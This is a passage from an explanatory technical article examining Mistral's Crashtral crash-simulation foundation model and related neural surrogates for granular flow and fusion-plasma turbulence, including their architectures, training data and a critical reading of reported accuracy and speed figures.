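Mistral's crash model is Crashtral, officially Mistral Crash Dynamics. Mistral announced it on 3 December 2026 as its first physics foundation model, a network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to narrower tasks. Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027, after which independent researchers will be able to test the model on vehicles of their choice. Until then, the evidence consists of Mistral's own experiments. *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) summarises them in the most detail.

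### Why crashes are harder than steady airflow

In a common frontal test, a car hits a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h (35 mph), or 15.64 metres per second. If its front crumples by 0.6 metres and it slows down evenly, its deceleration is:

a = v² / 2d = 15.64² / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 204 m/s²

This is about 21 times the acceleration of gravity (21 g), and the car stops after 77 milliseconds. A real car slows unevenly because its parts give way one after another. Dotson notes that metal buckles, folds, breaks and strikes other metal, and that each event can change what happens elsewhere in the vehicle. Ito, Katagiri and Shiraishi write in *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model–Orchestrated Workflow* that crashes are harder for surrogates than aerodynamics because of contact, material behaviour and abrupt changes of state.

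In a crash, two panels a millimetre apart exert no force on each other, then an instant later they collide and exert a large one. A crash solver has to keep checking which surfaces are touching, whereas in the airflow simulations the car's surface doesn't move.

When a crash compresses one of the long beams behind the bumper, the beam first shortens slightly and then suddenly buckles, folding sideways. A tiny change in thickness or shape can decide which way it folds, so two almost identical designs may deform differently. This causes the same problem as shock waves for a network trained with squared error. If half of the similar beams in its training data fold left and half fold right, the prediction with the lowest average error is a straight beam, which no simulation produced.

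Steel springs back from a small stretch, but beyond a certain stress it stays deformed. From then on, the stress depends on how the metal has been deformed before as well as on its current shape. Car designers rely on this permanent deformation to absorb the energy of an impact. For a 2,000-kilogram pickup travelling at about 56 km/h, that energy is ½mv², or about 245 kilojoules.

A crash solver handles all this by taking very small steps in time. At each step it adds up the forces on every node (a corner where elements meet), divides by the mass to get the acceleration, and moves the node accordingly. The calculation becomes unstable if a step lasts longer than a sound wave needs to cross the smallest element:

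Δt ≤ L / c

Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so an element 5 millimetres long limits the time step to a millionth of a second. Simulating a 100-millisecond crash then takes 100,000 steps.

### The training data

Mistral's researchers ran 55,049 full-vehicle simulations with the open-source solver OpenRadioss, which took about 12 million core-hours, according to Razzaq. They started from 10 vehicle models published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA and by CCSA, a crash research centre at George Mason University. For pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they used 39,824 simulations of eight of these vehicles.

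According to Faisal (2026) in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*, the paper calls this the largest crash dataset reported so far. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, 2026) describes a much smaller public alternative, with 825 full-vehicle simulations of a Dodge Neon, a Toyota Yaris and a Chevrolet Silverado, and more than 14,000 simulations of a single bumper beam hitting a pole.

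Crashtral's 39,824 pretraining simulations cover only eight vehicles, with about 5,000 runs each. More variants of those vehicles don't show the network how an unfamiliar one would fold.

Every simulation is of the same type of crash, a full-frontal impact against a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h. Crashtral accepts the impact speed as an input, but it can't have learned the effect of changing it, because the training data contains only one speed. At 64 km/h, for example, the structure would have to absorb 29 percent more energy.

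The pretraining meshes are also coarse by industrial standards, with 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes. Siemens' *Scalable vehicle crash design* reports that today's crash models have 6 to 8 million elements and projects 26 million by 2030. A mesh of thin sheet metal has roughly as many elements as nodes, so today's industrial models are at least twice as large as the pretraining meshes and can be more than ten times as large. Mistral tested separately whether the network can adapt to finer meshes.

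### Patches, parts and connectors

Crashtral's architecture, Armadillo, is a transformer whose tokens follow the structure of a finite element model. A car body is mostly thin sheet metal, which the mesh represents as flat elements (shells). Elements make up parts, such as door panels and beams, and welds, bolts and glue hold the parts together.

The software first divides each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements, and each patch becomes a token. It measures distance along the metal (geodesic distance) instead of straight through the air. Opposite walls of a hollow beam may be only a few centimetres apart, but they can fold in different directions, so they should not share a token. AB-UPT's supernode pooling, which combines all the points within a fixed radius, could mix points from both walls.

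According to Razzaq, this step reduces about 1 million elements to about 10,000 tokens. Self-attention then needs 10⁸ comparisons per layer, instead of the 10¹² it would need with one token per element. If the limit of 128 stayed the same, an industrial mesh with 20 million elements would have 20 times as many patches and need 400 times as many comparisons.

Self-attention among all the patches suits a crash because initially unconnected patches on different parts may collide later. Each part also has its own token, and attention among these tokens lets the network model effects across the whole vehicle more directly, such as an engine pushing back against the cabin.

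Every weld, bolt, joint and line of glue also gets a connector token, which uses cross-attention to exchange information with the patches that the connector joins. Without these tokens, the network would have to infer from position alone which panels are attached. It would often get this wrong, because two panels that are only close together look the same as two that are welded together, but behave very differently in an impact.

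### From the motion of a part to a single node

Armadillo predicts movement from coarse to fine. The displacement u of a node, meaning how far and in which direction it has moved since the impact began, is a sum of three terms:

u = u_part + u_patch + u_node

1. The network predicts one rigid motion for each part, a shift and a rotation that leave the part's shape unchanged.
2. For each patch it adds a further rigid correction and a quadratic one, which bends the patch into a smooth curve.
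3. For each node it adds whatever displacement remains.

The rigid motion of a part can be written with a rotation matrix R, a shift t and the part's centre c. For a node that starts at position x it gives:

u_part = (R − I)(x − c) + t

I is the identity matrix, so a part that does not rotate has R = I and simply moves by t.

The quadratic term matters because metal bends. If elements are 10 millimetres wide, a square patch of 128 elements is about 11 centimetres across. Bending it to a radius r moves a point at distance s from the centre line by about s²/2r. At a radius of 20 centimetres, the edges move by nearly 8 millimetres, none of which a rigid patch could reproduce.

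Splitting the displacement this way makes the last step much easier. In a frontal crash, the rear of the car hardly changes shape but keeps moving forward by about as much as the front crumples, perhaps 600 millimetres. If the network predicted each node's full displacement separately, small inconsistencies between neighbouring nodes would make undamaged panels look wrinkled. The rigid motion of each part accounts for nearly all of the movement at the rear and keeps the panels flat.

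A separate decoder predicts two quantities for every deformable shell element. One is plastic strain, the amount of permanent stretching. The other is the von Mises stress, which combines the stresses in different directions into a single value that engineers can compare with the strength of the metal. For a thin sheet with principal stresses σ₁ and σ₂ it is:

σ = √( σ₁² − σ₁σ₂ + σ₂² )

In principle, software could calculate the stretching from the predicted node positions, but those positions would have to be extremely precise. An error of 0.1 millimetres across a 10-millimetre element produces an error in strain of 1 percent, and ordinary steel starts to deform permanently at a strain of roughly 0.2 percent. Predicting stress and strain directly avoids this problem. However, separate decoders do not by themselves guarantee that the predicted stress is consistent with the predicted deformation,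 a drawback similar to that of AB-UPT's separately predicted vorticity.

### Predicting any moment directly

Crash surrogates often imitate the solver and move through time. NVIDIA (2026) describes a training recipe in which the network receives the undamaged mesh and predicts its deformation at one time step after another. In an autoregressive model, each prediction becomes the input for the next:

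xₖ₊₁ = G(xₖ)

Errors then feed on themselves. Suppose each step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. After n steps the total is:

eₙ = ε (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With a new error of 1 millimetre per step and a growth factor of 1.1, the total after 20 steps is 57 millimetres.

Crashtral takes the time t as an input, along with the vehicle and the impact speed v:

x(t) = F(vehicle, v, t)

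The model predicts the state of the car at a requested moment in one forward pass. It can do this because the initial design and the impact conditions determine the whole crash. A solver must calculate each state from the one before, but a network trained on finished simulations can learn to predict any later state directly from the starting conditions. An error in the prediction for 20 milliseconds therefore doesn't carry over to the one for 80 milliseconds. An engineer who only wants the moment of greatest crush can request just that moment.

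The network can accept any time as input, but it is not necessarily equally accurate at every time. Faisal reports that Crashtral tracks stress every 5 milliseconds. If the training data have the same spacing, a crash of 100 milliseconds provides 21 snapshots, and the network has to interpolate between them. Separate predictions may also be inconsistent with each other. For example, accumulated plastic strain never decreases in a real crash, but two independent forward passes could predict less of it at 60 milliseconds than at 55.

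Deceleration is harder to predict accurately than position. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) tested a Transolver that predicted the crash one time step at a time and was trained on sequences of several steps to limit the build-up of errors. Its predicted displacements at the driver's and passenger's footwells closely matched the solver's throughout the crash. Its velocities were less accurate, and its accelerations were worse still. The researchers suspect this is because the training loss measured only displacement.

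A network that predicts displacement directly has a similar weakness, because software must calculate the acceleration from positions at neighbouring times:

a(t) ≈ ( u(t + h) − 2u(t) + u(t − h) ) / h²

With a spacing h of 5 milliseconds, position errors of just 1 millimetre that alternate in sign would change the calculated deceleration by 160 m/s², or 16 g. Errors at neighbouring times are usually similar and largely cancel, but an accurate shape still does not guarantee an accurate deceleration.

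### Accuracy on a familiar pickup

Mistral's researchers first compared Armadillo with seven other architectures on a single vehicle, a pickup. The strongest competitor in displacement was SMART, presumably the aerodynamics transformer that rivalled AB-UPT on cars and wings. Razzaq gives these displacement errors in millimetres:

| Size | Armadillo parameters | Armadillo | SMART | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
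| S | 29 million | 7.80 | 9.22 | 15% |
| M | 358 million | 7.33 | 8.81 | 17% |
| L | 1.5 billion | 7.11 | 8.48 | 16% |

An average error of 7 millimetres is small compared with a crumple zone that shortens by perhaps 600 millimetres. It is weaker evidence that the model predicts local detail accurately, because the average includes large areas that barely deform.

Architecture mattered more than size here. The smallest Armadillo had a lower error than the largest SMART, and increasing Armadillo from 29 million to 1.5 billion parameters, about 50 times as many, reduced its error by only 9 percent. A larger network evidently helps little when the training simulations cover only one vehicle. Mistral's argument for scale depends on training with many vehicles.

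The models differ much more clearly in bending error, an angle that apparently measures how far off the predicted folds in the metal are. It was 0.71 degrees for Armadillo, 0.92 for CrashSolver (the network Elrefaie designed specifically for crashes) and 2.83 for SMART. Across a 10-millimetre element, an error of 2.83 degrees misplaces the metal by only half a millimetre. That would hardly affect SMART's average displacement error but could make smooth metal look crumpled, so the bending error may be more useful for judging how a beam folds.

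Razzaq reports that Armadillo also took less computation to train than its competitors. As in the first comparisons of AB-UPT, the developers trained all the competing models themselves, so an outside test could show a smaller lead.

### What the people inside would feel

A car structure can deform exactly as planned and still slow down too abruptly for its occupants. The occupant load criterion (OLC) estimates this from the car's motion alone. It assumes an idealised occupant who keeps moving at the impact speed v₀ until they are 65 millimetres further forward relative to the car. From then on, a perfect seat belt slows them at a constant rate, so that they come to rest relative to the car after another 235 millimetres. That constant rate is the OLC. With v(t) for the car's speed, t₁ for the moment the belt starts to act and t₂ for the end, the definition is:

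∫ (v₀ − v(t)) dt = 0.065 m, from 0 to t₁

∫ (v₀ − OLC·(t − t₁) − v(t)) dt = 0.235 m, from t₁ to t₂

v₀ − OLC·(t₂ − t₁) = v(t₂)

The OLC is about 25 g for the car that slows evenly over 0.6 metres and does not rebound. This is higher than the car's own deceleration of 21 g because the occupant starts slowing down later than the car does.

On 128 held-out crashes, Crashtral's mean absolute error in OLC was 0.56 g, or about 2 percent of 25 g, with an R² of 0.96. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, these results imply that the OLC values in the test have a standard deviation of about 3.5 g, so the crashes must differ considerably in severity. An engineer comparing two versions of the same beam may be looking for a difference of less than half a g. An error of 0.56 g could then reverse the ranking, unless the errors for similar designs are similar.

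Schock (2026), in *Mistral Crashtral*, gives errors from another test, on 873 pickup crashes:

| Quantity | Mistral's model (%) | SMART (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLC | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Peak deceleration (5 ms) | 5.65 | 7.37 |
| Change in speed (ΔV) | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The very low error for the change in speed is weak evidence that either model is accurate. Every car hits the wall at 56.3 km/h and ends up moving slowly backwards, so the total change is 56.3 km/h plus a small rebound, and a model that always predicted the average would also do well. The peak deceleration is a much stricter test because it depends on what happens within a few milliseconds. Its error is eight times that of the OLC, which benefits from averaging over most of the crash.

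### One network for eight vehicles

Mistral's main claim is that one network can learn crash physics from many vehicles and improve as the data and the network grow. To test this, the researchers compared a generalist model trained on eight vehicles with eight specialist models, each trained on one of them. *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the generalist with 1.5 billion parameters was more accurate than the specialists at the same computing budget.

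The generalist didn't do better just because it trained for longer, since the training budgets were equal. Simulations of the other seven vehicles most likely helped it predict the eighth. In the experiment with wings, by contrast, combining two flight speeds brought AB-UPT no overall benefit. A plausible reason for the difference is that the crashes have more in common. The impact is always the same, and steel beams fold in similar ways in different vehicles.

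Razzaq points out that the generalist's advantage depends on scale. A customer who chooses a smaller version to save computing power can't assume that it would beat a specialist. The comparison also used vehicles from the generalist's training data, so it doesn't show how well the generalist handles new ones.

SHIFT-Crash is a commercial example of the specialist approach. Luminary, the company behind SHIFT-SUV and SHIFT-Wing, launched it at an engineering congress in Detroit in April 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Luminary Unveils SHIFT-Crash* (2026). Like Crashtral, it predicts deformation and stress across the whole vehicle in seconds. It was trained on 5,000 simulations of one car, the 2010 Toyota Yaris, about as many as Crashtral had per vehicle. Its reference case is also a full-frontal crash at 56 km/h.

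DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction* reports that Luminary describes its model as reusable, retaining what it has learned about crash physics across vehicle programmes. Simulations of a single car cannot test that claim, and Mistral has much better evidence on this point. No shared benchmark shows which of the two companies' models is more accurate on a Yaris.

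### An unfamiliar pickup

The hardest test of generalisation is zero-shot prediction, in which the network predicts crashes for a vehicle it has never trained on. Only two of the 10 vehicles were outside the pretraining data. On an unseen pickup, Crashtral's displacement error was 106.2 millimetres, too large for an engineer to judge whether the footwell stays intact. Crashtral therefore has to train on a new vehicle before it is useful for designing that vehicle.

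Fine-tuning on 100 simulations of the new pickup reduced the error by 84 percent, to 16.9 millimetres. This is a large improvement for so few simulations, but the error is still more than twice what Armadillo reached on the familiar pickup. The phrase "millimeter-scale accuracy" in Mistral's announcement describes the results for the familiar pickup better than those for the new one.

How much pretraining saves depends on the kind of new task:

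| New task | Simulations needed with pretraining | Simulations needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar truck, to a set accuracy | 44 | 108 |
| Much finer mesh | 1 for every 18 needed without | 18 for every 1 needed with |

Schock and Faisal both report that pretraining saved 64 simulations for the truck, compared with training a model on that vehicle alone. This cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of about 2.5. The saving is useful but far smaller than the factor of 18 in Mistral's highlights, which applies to the finer mesh. A carmaker starting a new vehicle should expect a factor closer to 2.5.

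The result for finer meshes still matters because it addresses the gap between public vehicle models and those carmakers use. Faisal describes the new meshes as ten times finer than those in pretraining and gives a relative error of about 3 percent after fine-tuning. As with air pressure, the practical size of that error depends on the denominator. If the researchers divided by the full displacement, including the whole car's forward movement, a 3 percent error on a displacement of 600 millimetres would be 18 millimetres.

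These savings are more consistent than the fine-tuning results for car aerodynamics, where networks pretrained on DrivAerML often did no better than networks trained from scratch. Crashtral was trained on about 100 times as many simulations, and the type of crash stayed the same when the vehicle changed. Nobody has tested how much of the benefit would remain if the vehicle and the type of crash both changed.

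### Crashes and injuries outside the tests

Carmakers have to protect people in many kinds of crash, and Mistral has tested only one, the full-frontal impact. According to Faisal, it plans to add side and rear impacts in later versions. The current data also contain no crashes at an angle, between two vehicles, or in which only part of the front hits the obstacle. In a full-frontal impact, the beams on both sides share the load. When only one side hits, that side has to absorb much more energy and the car rotates, so a model that is accurate for full-frontal impacts won't necessarily be accurate for these.

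Other researchers have begun to study some of these cases. *BAT-NO* (2026), which presents a surrogate for individual vehicle components, describes earlier work on whole cars that slide sideways into a pole. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) uses a full-vehicle model from the carmaker SEAT. This is closer to industrial practice than using public vehicle models, but the model and its simulation data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments or try Crashtral on the same data.

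O'Shei doubts whether the predictions will hold for unusual crumple zones and new composites. The doubt is reasonable, since a composite can shatter where steel would fold, and Crashtral's zero-shot predictions were poor even for another pickup.

Crashtral predicts what happens to the vehicle, not to people. Its outputs are displacement, stress and plastic strain, and the OLC represents the occupant as a single mass held by a perfect belt. Crashtral cannot show how an airbag opens, whether a head strikes the steering wheel or how much force acts on the chest. It doesn't cover pedestrians either. The surrogate by Ito and colleagues deals with pedestrian leg injuries, which depend more on the bumper's local stiffness than on how the whole front end collapses.

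These gaps limit how much development time the model can save. Johannes Brandstetter told Dotson that crash simulation takes up roughly 30 percent of the time between a car's first design and its production, and that faster predictions could shorten a three-year development to two. But 30 percent of three years is less than 11 months, so carmakers would not save a full year even if they eliminated all the time they spend on crash simulation, including the side and rear impacts that Crashtral does not cover. Neil Ashton, Mistral's vice president of computational engineering, describes a more modest use, in which engineers narrow down their designs with the model and then run fewer long simulations.

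## Granular flow and plasma turbulence

Mistral's claim that one class of model transfers across engineering fields is hard to judge from cars and wings alone, since both involve air flowing around a solid shape. Two papers on Mistral's May research list cover very different physics. *NeuralDEM* (Alkin, Kronlachner and colleagues, 2024) predicts the flow of grains and powders, and *GyroSwin* (Paischer, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) predicts turbulence in the plasma of a fusion reactor. Both models must also predict how the system changes over time.

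### The discrete element method

Mines, steelworks and drug makers all process materials that consist of separate particles. Engineers simulate these materials with the discrete element method (DEM), which tracks every particle. For a particle of mass m and velocity v, the solver applies Newton's second law:

m dv/dt = F_gravity + F_contact + F_gas

When two particles touch, the solver lets them overlap slightly and treats the contact as a spring with a damper. The force pushing them apart is:

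F_n = kδ − γw

Here k is the stiffness, δ the overlap, γ the damping and w the speed at which the particles separate. Friction acts sideways up to a limit of μF_n, where μ is the friction coefficient. Beyond that limit, the particles slide.

Hard particles bounce off each other so quickly that the solver needs time steps of about 10 microseconds. Simulating 40 seconds therefore takes 4 million steps, or about 10¹² particle updates for 250,000 particles. An industrial reactor contains orders of magnitude more particles.

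DEM is also laborious to set up. Engineers can rarely measure the friction of a single irregular grain, so they adjust the values until the simulation reproduces a laboratory measurement, such as the slope of a heap. They have to repeat this calibration when the material changes, for example by absorbing moisture. Merging grains into larger parcels reduces the number of particles, but the simulation still needs small time steps and calibration.

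### Bulk behaviour instead of particles

Engineers usually want to know how fast a container empties or how well two powders mix, and they rarely need the position of each grain. So NeuralDEM predicts continuous fields, using time steps at least 1,000 times longer than the solver's.

A smooth field loses the small, irregular movements of individual grains, so grains moved according to the predicted field would soon overlap, which is physically impossible. Alkin and colleagues avoid this by training the network to predict the bulk quantities directly. For instance, one field gives the probability that a position contains material, and another gives where that material started.

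The network extends the Universal Physics Transformer with a separate branch for each group of quantities. The main branches predict the quantities that determine the next state. For particles in a gas, one main branch handles the movement of the particles, and another handles the gas velocity and the share of space that particles fill. In each block, the main branches combine their tokens for self-attention and then separate again. Side branches predict further quantities, such as the degree of mixing. They receive information from the main branches but send none back, much as AB-UPT's query points receive information from the anchors.

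### A hopper and a fluidised bed

The first test case is a hopper, a container that empties through an opening at the bottom. Alkin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with about 250,000 particles each, varying the slope of the floor and the friction, and trained the network on 800 of them. A hopper empties so steadily that the slope, the friction and the elapsed time determine its state, so the network can take time as an input, as Crashtral does.

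On test simulations, its average error was 0.19 seconds for the time the hopper takes to drain and 0.41 percent for the material left behind. It also reproduced the difference between hoppers that empty layer by layer and those in which the upper layers sink through a central funnel and leave first.

The researchers then replaced the friction of single grains with two bulk properties that a laboratory can measure by shearing a sample. The drainage error rose to 0.40 seconds, which may be acceptable given that this approach skips the calibration. However, the measurements came from simulated samples, so the test doesn't show that the method works for a real powder.

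The solver needed three hours on 16 processor cores to simulate 40 seconds of flow. The fastest version of the network needed 1.4 seconds on one GPU, or 8 seconds to make predictions at all 250,000 particle positions. On the same 16 cores as the solver, this version took 41 seconds, about 260 times faster than the solver.

The second test case is a fluidised bed, in which air blown in from below makes the particles churn like a boiling liquid. The air pushes each particle with a force of roughly:

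F_gas ≈ −V∇p + β(u − v)

V is the particle's volume, p the air pressure, u the air velocity and β a drag coefficient. The particle pushes back on the air with equal force, so a conventional simulation has to couple DEM with CFD. The simulated bed had 500,000 particles and 160,000 air cells. The researchers trained a network with about 850 million parameters on 360 simulations that differed only in the air speed and the initial packing of the particles.

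To simulate 3 seconds of flow in the fluidised bed, the solver took six hours on 64 cores and the network took 11 seconds on one GPU. The paper's "real-time" label for NeuralDEM is accurate for the hopper but not yet for the bed.

### Rollout and accumulating errors

The bubbles in a fluidised bed depend on what happened a moment earlier, so NeuralDEM predicts the bed by rollout, as the autoregressive crash models do, using each prediction as the input for the next. Each step covers 0.01 seconds, so a 28-second run takes 2,800 steps.

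Errors can build up during rollout, as they do in those crash models. The network also trains on accurate states from the solver but in use receives its own slightly wrong predictions. These may be unlike anything in its training data, so its next prediction tends to be worse. *TRACE* (Zhou, Yousefpour and colleagues, 2026) lists common remedies, including adding noise to the training inputs so that the network learns to cope with imperfect states, and training it on several consecutive steps of its own predictions.

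Even a nearly perfect network would eventually lose track of individual bubbles or eddies in a chaotic system, and no remedy can prevent this, because small errors grow too quickly. If the difference between two states doubles at every step, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 10⁻¹⁶ × 2⁵³ ≈ 0.9 after 53 steps, which is nearly as large as a typical value of 1.

Conventional solvers also lose track of individual eddies. In *gyaradax*, Galletti, Volkmann and Brandstetter (2026) ran two plasma solvers three times each from identical starting conditions. Rounding differences made the runs diverge once turbulence set in. Yet across a validation set of 46 configurations, the average heat flux was 90.9 with one solver and 91.3 with the other. A network that matched every eddy of one run would be reproducing details specific to that run, whereas the average is a property of the plasma.

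For the same reason, Alkin and colleagues judge their fluidised bed predictions by long-term averages. Over 28 seconds, nearly ten times the length of the training sequences, the average air velocity and particle distribution resembled the solver's. The particles mixed at about the right rate, and their total mass barely changed, although nothing in the network enforces conservation of mass. But the paper shows these results as images and curves without error percentages, so they are hard to compare with other models' results.

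Averages are not enough for engineers who need to know what individual grains do. TRACE, a newer model from a group led by the University of Melbourne, tracks each grain and stores a memory for every contact, because friction depends on how far two grains have already slid against each other. In simulations of collapsing columns, its position errors over long rollouts were 31 to 62 percent lower than those of two earlier networks. However, it ran only 9 to 12 times faster than its reference solver, so tracking grains gives up most of the speed that NeuralDEM gains. *A neural accelerated roughness-resolved Discrete Element Method (Rough-DEM) for modeling granular systems* (2026) keeps the DEM solver and uses a network for only part of the contact calculation, because errors from a larger replacement could accumulate over the simulation.

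### The five dimensions of a plasma

A fusion reactor uses a magnetic field to confine plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Turbulence carries heat out of the plasma towards the wall, and reactor designers need to know this heat flux.

A plasma can contain more than 10²⁰ particles, far too many to track. Physicists instead calculate a distribution function f, which gives the density of particles at each position and velocity. Position and velocity have three components each, which makes six dimensions. But charged particles circle tightly around the magnetic field lines, and averaging over their place on the circle removes one dimension. The remaining five are:

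f(x, y, s, v∥, μ)

Here x and y are positions across the magnetic field and s is the position along it. The particle's speed along the field is v∥. The last coordinate is the magnetic moment, which describes how fast the particle circles and has nothing to do with friction:

μ = m v⊥² / 2B

The speed of circling is v⊥, and B is the strength of the field. Physicists call this description gyrokinetics. The heat flux is an integral over all five dimensions:

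Q = ∫ C v² φ f dv∥ dμ dx dy ds

C contains geometric factors, v² represents the particles' energy, and φ is the electric potential, which depends on f. The particles create the electric field that moves them, and this feedback produces turbulence, much as the term (u·∇)u does in air.

Each snapshot in the GyroSwin data has about 11 million grid points (32 × 8 × 16 × 85 × 32). The network groups them into 4,352 tokens and applies self-attention only within windows of up to 288 neighbouring tokens. This reduces the comparisons per layer from 19 million to about 1.3 million. The next block shifts the windows by half their width, so information gradually spreads across the whole plasma. A second branch predicts the electric potential, which has only three dimensions, and exchanges information with the first branch through cross-attention.

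Paischer and colleagues also give the network the zonal flows as a separate input. These broad flows limit the turbulence by tearing eddies apart.

### Errors in heat flux

Full gyrokinetic simulations take so much computation that fusion researchers normally use reduced models. A quasilinear model calculates how each wave in the plasma would grow if the waves didn't affect one another, then estimates the heat flux with a formula fitted to full simulations. Paischer and colleagues used the formula from the QuaLiKiz model. They also tested Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, for predicting the heat flux from just four numbers describing the plasma and its magnetic field.

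The test set had six simulations within the range of the training data and five outside it. The table gives root-mean-square errors in heat flux for models fitted to 48 or 241 simulations. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 120.

| Model | Within range, 48 | Outside range, 48 | Within range, 241 | Outside range, 241 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear | 89.5 | 95.2 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
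| Gaussian process regression | 43.8 | 59.3 | 37.0 | 25.9 |
| GyroSwin, small | 47.4 | 59.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| GyroSwin, large | – | – | 18.4 | 26.4 |

The paper's main results compare GyroSwin trained on 241 simulations with reduced models fitted to 48, which exaggerates GyroSwin's lead. With equal data, GyroSwin is still two to three times as accurate as the quasilinear model. Outside the training range, however, the large GyroSwin does no better than a regression on four numbers. The small version does better than the regression, but five test cases are too few to establish which size is better.

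GyroSwin also predicts the turbulence, which the regression cannot do. But accurate heat flux is only weak evidence that the predicted turbulence is correct, because the average flux comes from a separate part of the network that the researchers trained on flux values. In an experiment with 48 simulations, the flux error without that part was 116 within the training range and 121 outside it, about as bad as predicting zero.

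The direct evidence on the turbulence is mixed. The large network's rollouts stayed above a 0.1 correlation with the solver for about 110 steps, but a correlation that low indicates almost no resemblance. The predicted zonal flows looked like a smoothed version of the solver's, and in some test cases they were entirely wrong.

### Sampling turbulence without a rollout

GyroSwin has to start from a snapshot of fully developed turbulence, which the conventional solver takes 25 to 30 minutes to produce. Its successor, GyroFlow, does not need this snapshot. Galletti, Gutenbrunner and colleagues developed GyroFlow at the university in Linz, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Mistral, and present it in *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026).

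GyroFlow assumes that the average over one long simulation equals the average over many independent snapshots of developed turbulence:

(1/T) ∫ Q(t) dt ≈ (1/K) Σ Q(f_k)

T is the length of the simulation, and f_k is one of K snapshots. The network creates each snapshot by turning random noise, in 15 steps, into a state typical of the requested plasma conditions. No snapshot depends on an earlier one, so errors can't accumulate over time.

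On the same test cases, GyroFlow's heat flux errors were 14.4 within the training range and 16.4 outside it. It produced 64 snapshots in 0.04 seconds. GyroSwin took one second, after the solver had spent half an hour simulating the start. A GyroSwin trained to simulate the start as well took 20 seconds, and its errors were 30 within the training range and 33 outside it.

The same paper casts doubt on an earlier result from *GyroSwin*, which reports a correlation of 0.87 between the large network and the solver for how the heat flux is divided among waves of different sizes. Galletti and colleagues list 0.48 for the public version of that network and don't explain the difference.

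GyroFlow's method suits only systems that settle into a statistically steady state, which rules out an emptying hopper or a car crash. Both plasma models also cover a simplified case in which the electrons respond passively and only one kind of ion moves. Extending them would require new simulations, and a single run can produce tens of terabytes of data, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Compression of High-Dimensional Plasma Data* (2026).

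### What transfers between domains

The models in Mistral's line represent their physics in quite different ways:

| Model | What a token represents | How information spreads | How it handles time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | A point on a surface or in the air | Through a sample of anchor points | One fixed field |
| Crashtral | A patch of metal, a part or a connector | Among all patches | Time as an input |
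| NeuralDEM (fluidised bed) | A group of particles or a block of air | Among all tokens of the main branches | Rollout |
| GyroSwin | A block of the five-dimensional grid | Within shifting windows | Rollout |

Many components carry over between the models. All four use attention. NeuralDEM condenses particles into tokens by supernode pooling, as AB-UPT does with points on a car. AB-UPT, NeuralDEM and GyroSwin each have branches that exchange information, and they take in conditions such as air speed or temperature gradient by scaling and shifting the tokens. Each network is also trained on finished solver runs.

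A complete architecture transfers less well. Transolver came close to AB-UPT on cars and wings, and Paischer and colleagues retrained it on 48 plasma simulations. Its rollouts stayed above the 0.1 correlation threshold for about 10 steps and took 3.1 seconds per step, compared with 18 steps and 0.012 seconds for GyroSwin. The researchers did not test AB-UPT. Mistral's claim therefore holds if "the same model class" means transformers with shared components, but a company can't assume that an architecture designed for cars will work well on plasma after retraining.

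The papers give no evidence that trained weights transfer between these different fields. The researchers trained each network on simulations from its own field, and neither paper tests whether starting from another field's weights would reduce the number of simulations needed. Some layers would need replacing because a network that takes in points on a car cannot take in five-dimensional plasma data. The successful fine-tuning on aircraft and crashes stayed within one kind of physics.

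Johannes Brandstetter, a co-author of both papers, has been more cautious than Mistral was in its May post. Dotson reports that when Mistral announced Crashtral in December 2026, Brandstetter warned that it may be difficult to use one AI model across many engineering domains. A model that works well for crashes may not suit semiconductor design or aerospace engineering, although Mistral could reuse what it has learned about representing shapes, training models and validating their outputs.

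## Running time, training cost and break-even

Every new kind of physics needs its own training simulations, so a surrogate that predicts very quickly can still take a lot of computing to build. Mistral's advertised times cover a single prediction by a trained network. A company deciding whether to build one also has to count the solver runs that produce its training data.

### Prediction times

Developers have published these times for single predictions:

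| Model and task | Output | GPU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, AhmedML, all fields | 22 million points | H100 | 1.5 s |
| AB-UPT, SHIFT-SUV, surface | 3 million points | not named | 2.1 s |
| AB-UPT, SHIFT-SUV, all fields | 48 million points | not named | 33.6 s |
| AB-UPT, SHIFT-Wing, surface from CAD | 200,000 points | not named | 0.6 s |
| AB-UPT, SHIFT-Wing, surface from solver mesh | 3 million points | not named | 8.4 s |
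| AB-UPT, SHIFT-Wing, all fields | 9 million points | not named | 25.2 s |
| Crashtral, one moment of a crash | 20 million nodes | H200 | 9 s |

Within each SHIFT dataset, the running time is proportional to the number of points, as expected with anchor attention. But the time per point differs between datasets, from about 0.7 microseconds on the SUVs to 2.8 microseconds on the wings, even though the wing network uses half as many anchors. Numerical precision is a likely reason, since Alkin and colleagues trained the wing networks with 32-bit numbers and the car networks mostly with 16-bit ones. The time per point on AhmedML is a tenth of that on the SUVs. The SUV times are probably for the larger network, but that would explain only part of the gap, so these times are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

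The 0.6-second running time is the most useful figure for a wing designer, because a CAD surface with 200,000 triangles is enough to calculate lift and drag. Predicting the solver's full output takes about 40 times as long.

The 9 seconds that Razzaq reports for Crashtral covers one moment of the crash. A 50-frame trajectory would take seven and a half minutes on the same GPU. The frames are independent, so 50 GPUs could produce them all in 9 seconds, with the same total GPU time. Mistral's phrase "in seconds" fits a smaller mesh or a few selected moments better than a full trajectory on an industrial mesh. If the time is proportional to the number of nodes, 50 frames of a 2-million-node mesh, a typical size in the pretraining data, would take about 45 seconds.

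### What the solvers cost

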